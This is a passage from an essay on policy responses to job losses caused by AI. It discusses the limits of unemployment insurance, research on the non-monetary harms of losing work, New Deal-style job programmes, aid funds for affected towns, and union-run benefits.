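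Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, from November 2026, argues that uncertainty about AI doesn't excuse failing to enact policies that could help workers now. This is a useful objection to a plan that waits for 10% unemployment. Equitable Growth is also less confident than The Argument that unemployment insurance can meet most of the need. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, says that sweeping displacement would require other policies too. In his earlier paper for the think tank, Leibenluft wanted aid that matches the scale of the losses, arrives quickly and lets workers choose their own future. He also wanted stronger bargaining rights and incentives for AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. He worried that politicians would otherwise use the promise of aid as an excuse not to prevent losses,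 as he thinks they did with trade.

### What money does not replace

A cheque for the full $50,000 might still leave the clerk worse off. Leibenluft stresses that losing a job, an income or a place in the community harms people in a way that never having had it does not. Hyman and colleagues cite research linking displacement to higher mortality and to worse schooling for workers' children, though lost income probably explains part of both effects.

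In an experiment in Bangladesh, published in 2022, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues gave some Rohingya refugees a simple job and others the same amount of money without work. The job improved mental wellbeing considerably more than the money alone did, and 66% of the workers were willing to continue for a time without pay. Refugees with almost nothing else to do may value a job more than a clerk who has handled complaints for ten years does.

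Some of the harm of losing a job seems to come from what unemployment means to people. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in 2014 that unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, although their days had hardly changed. If that holds more widely, early retirement on a decent pension could restore some of the standing that a 60-year-old clerk loses, though it would not suit a 30-year-old.

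Franklin Roosevelt chose to create jobs in the 1930s, although his aides told him that cheques would cost much less. Sperling cites evidence that young men who joined the Civilian Conservation Corps, one of the schemes, earned 4.6% more over their lives and lived longer. He wants a modern equivalent in care and other public services. Such jobs could give people a purpose, but a translator with 20 years' experience would not use her skills in them and may reasonably see them as a demotion.

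Towns are harder to compensate than individuals. After the North American Free Trade Agreement, Congress created a fund for counties that lost jobs. It took more than three years to start paying out and received less than $45 million in total. AI may spread its losses more evenly across the country. That would spare some towns the concentrated losses that the old ports suffered, but it would also give fewer members of Congress a reason to ask for help.

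Payments also do not restore the political influence that people could lose along with their work. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, so that people who lose their jobs come into contact with an organisation that can represent them. Unions help run unemployment funds in Denmark, Sweden and Finland, where union membership rates are far higher than in the United States. Such a union could lobby for the retailer's former clerks and keep them in touch with one another, but it could not call a strike, because the call centre has no staff.
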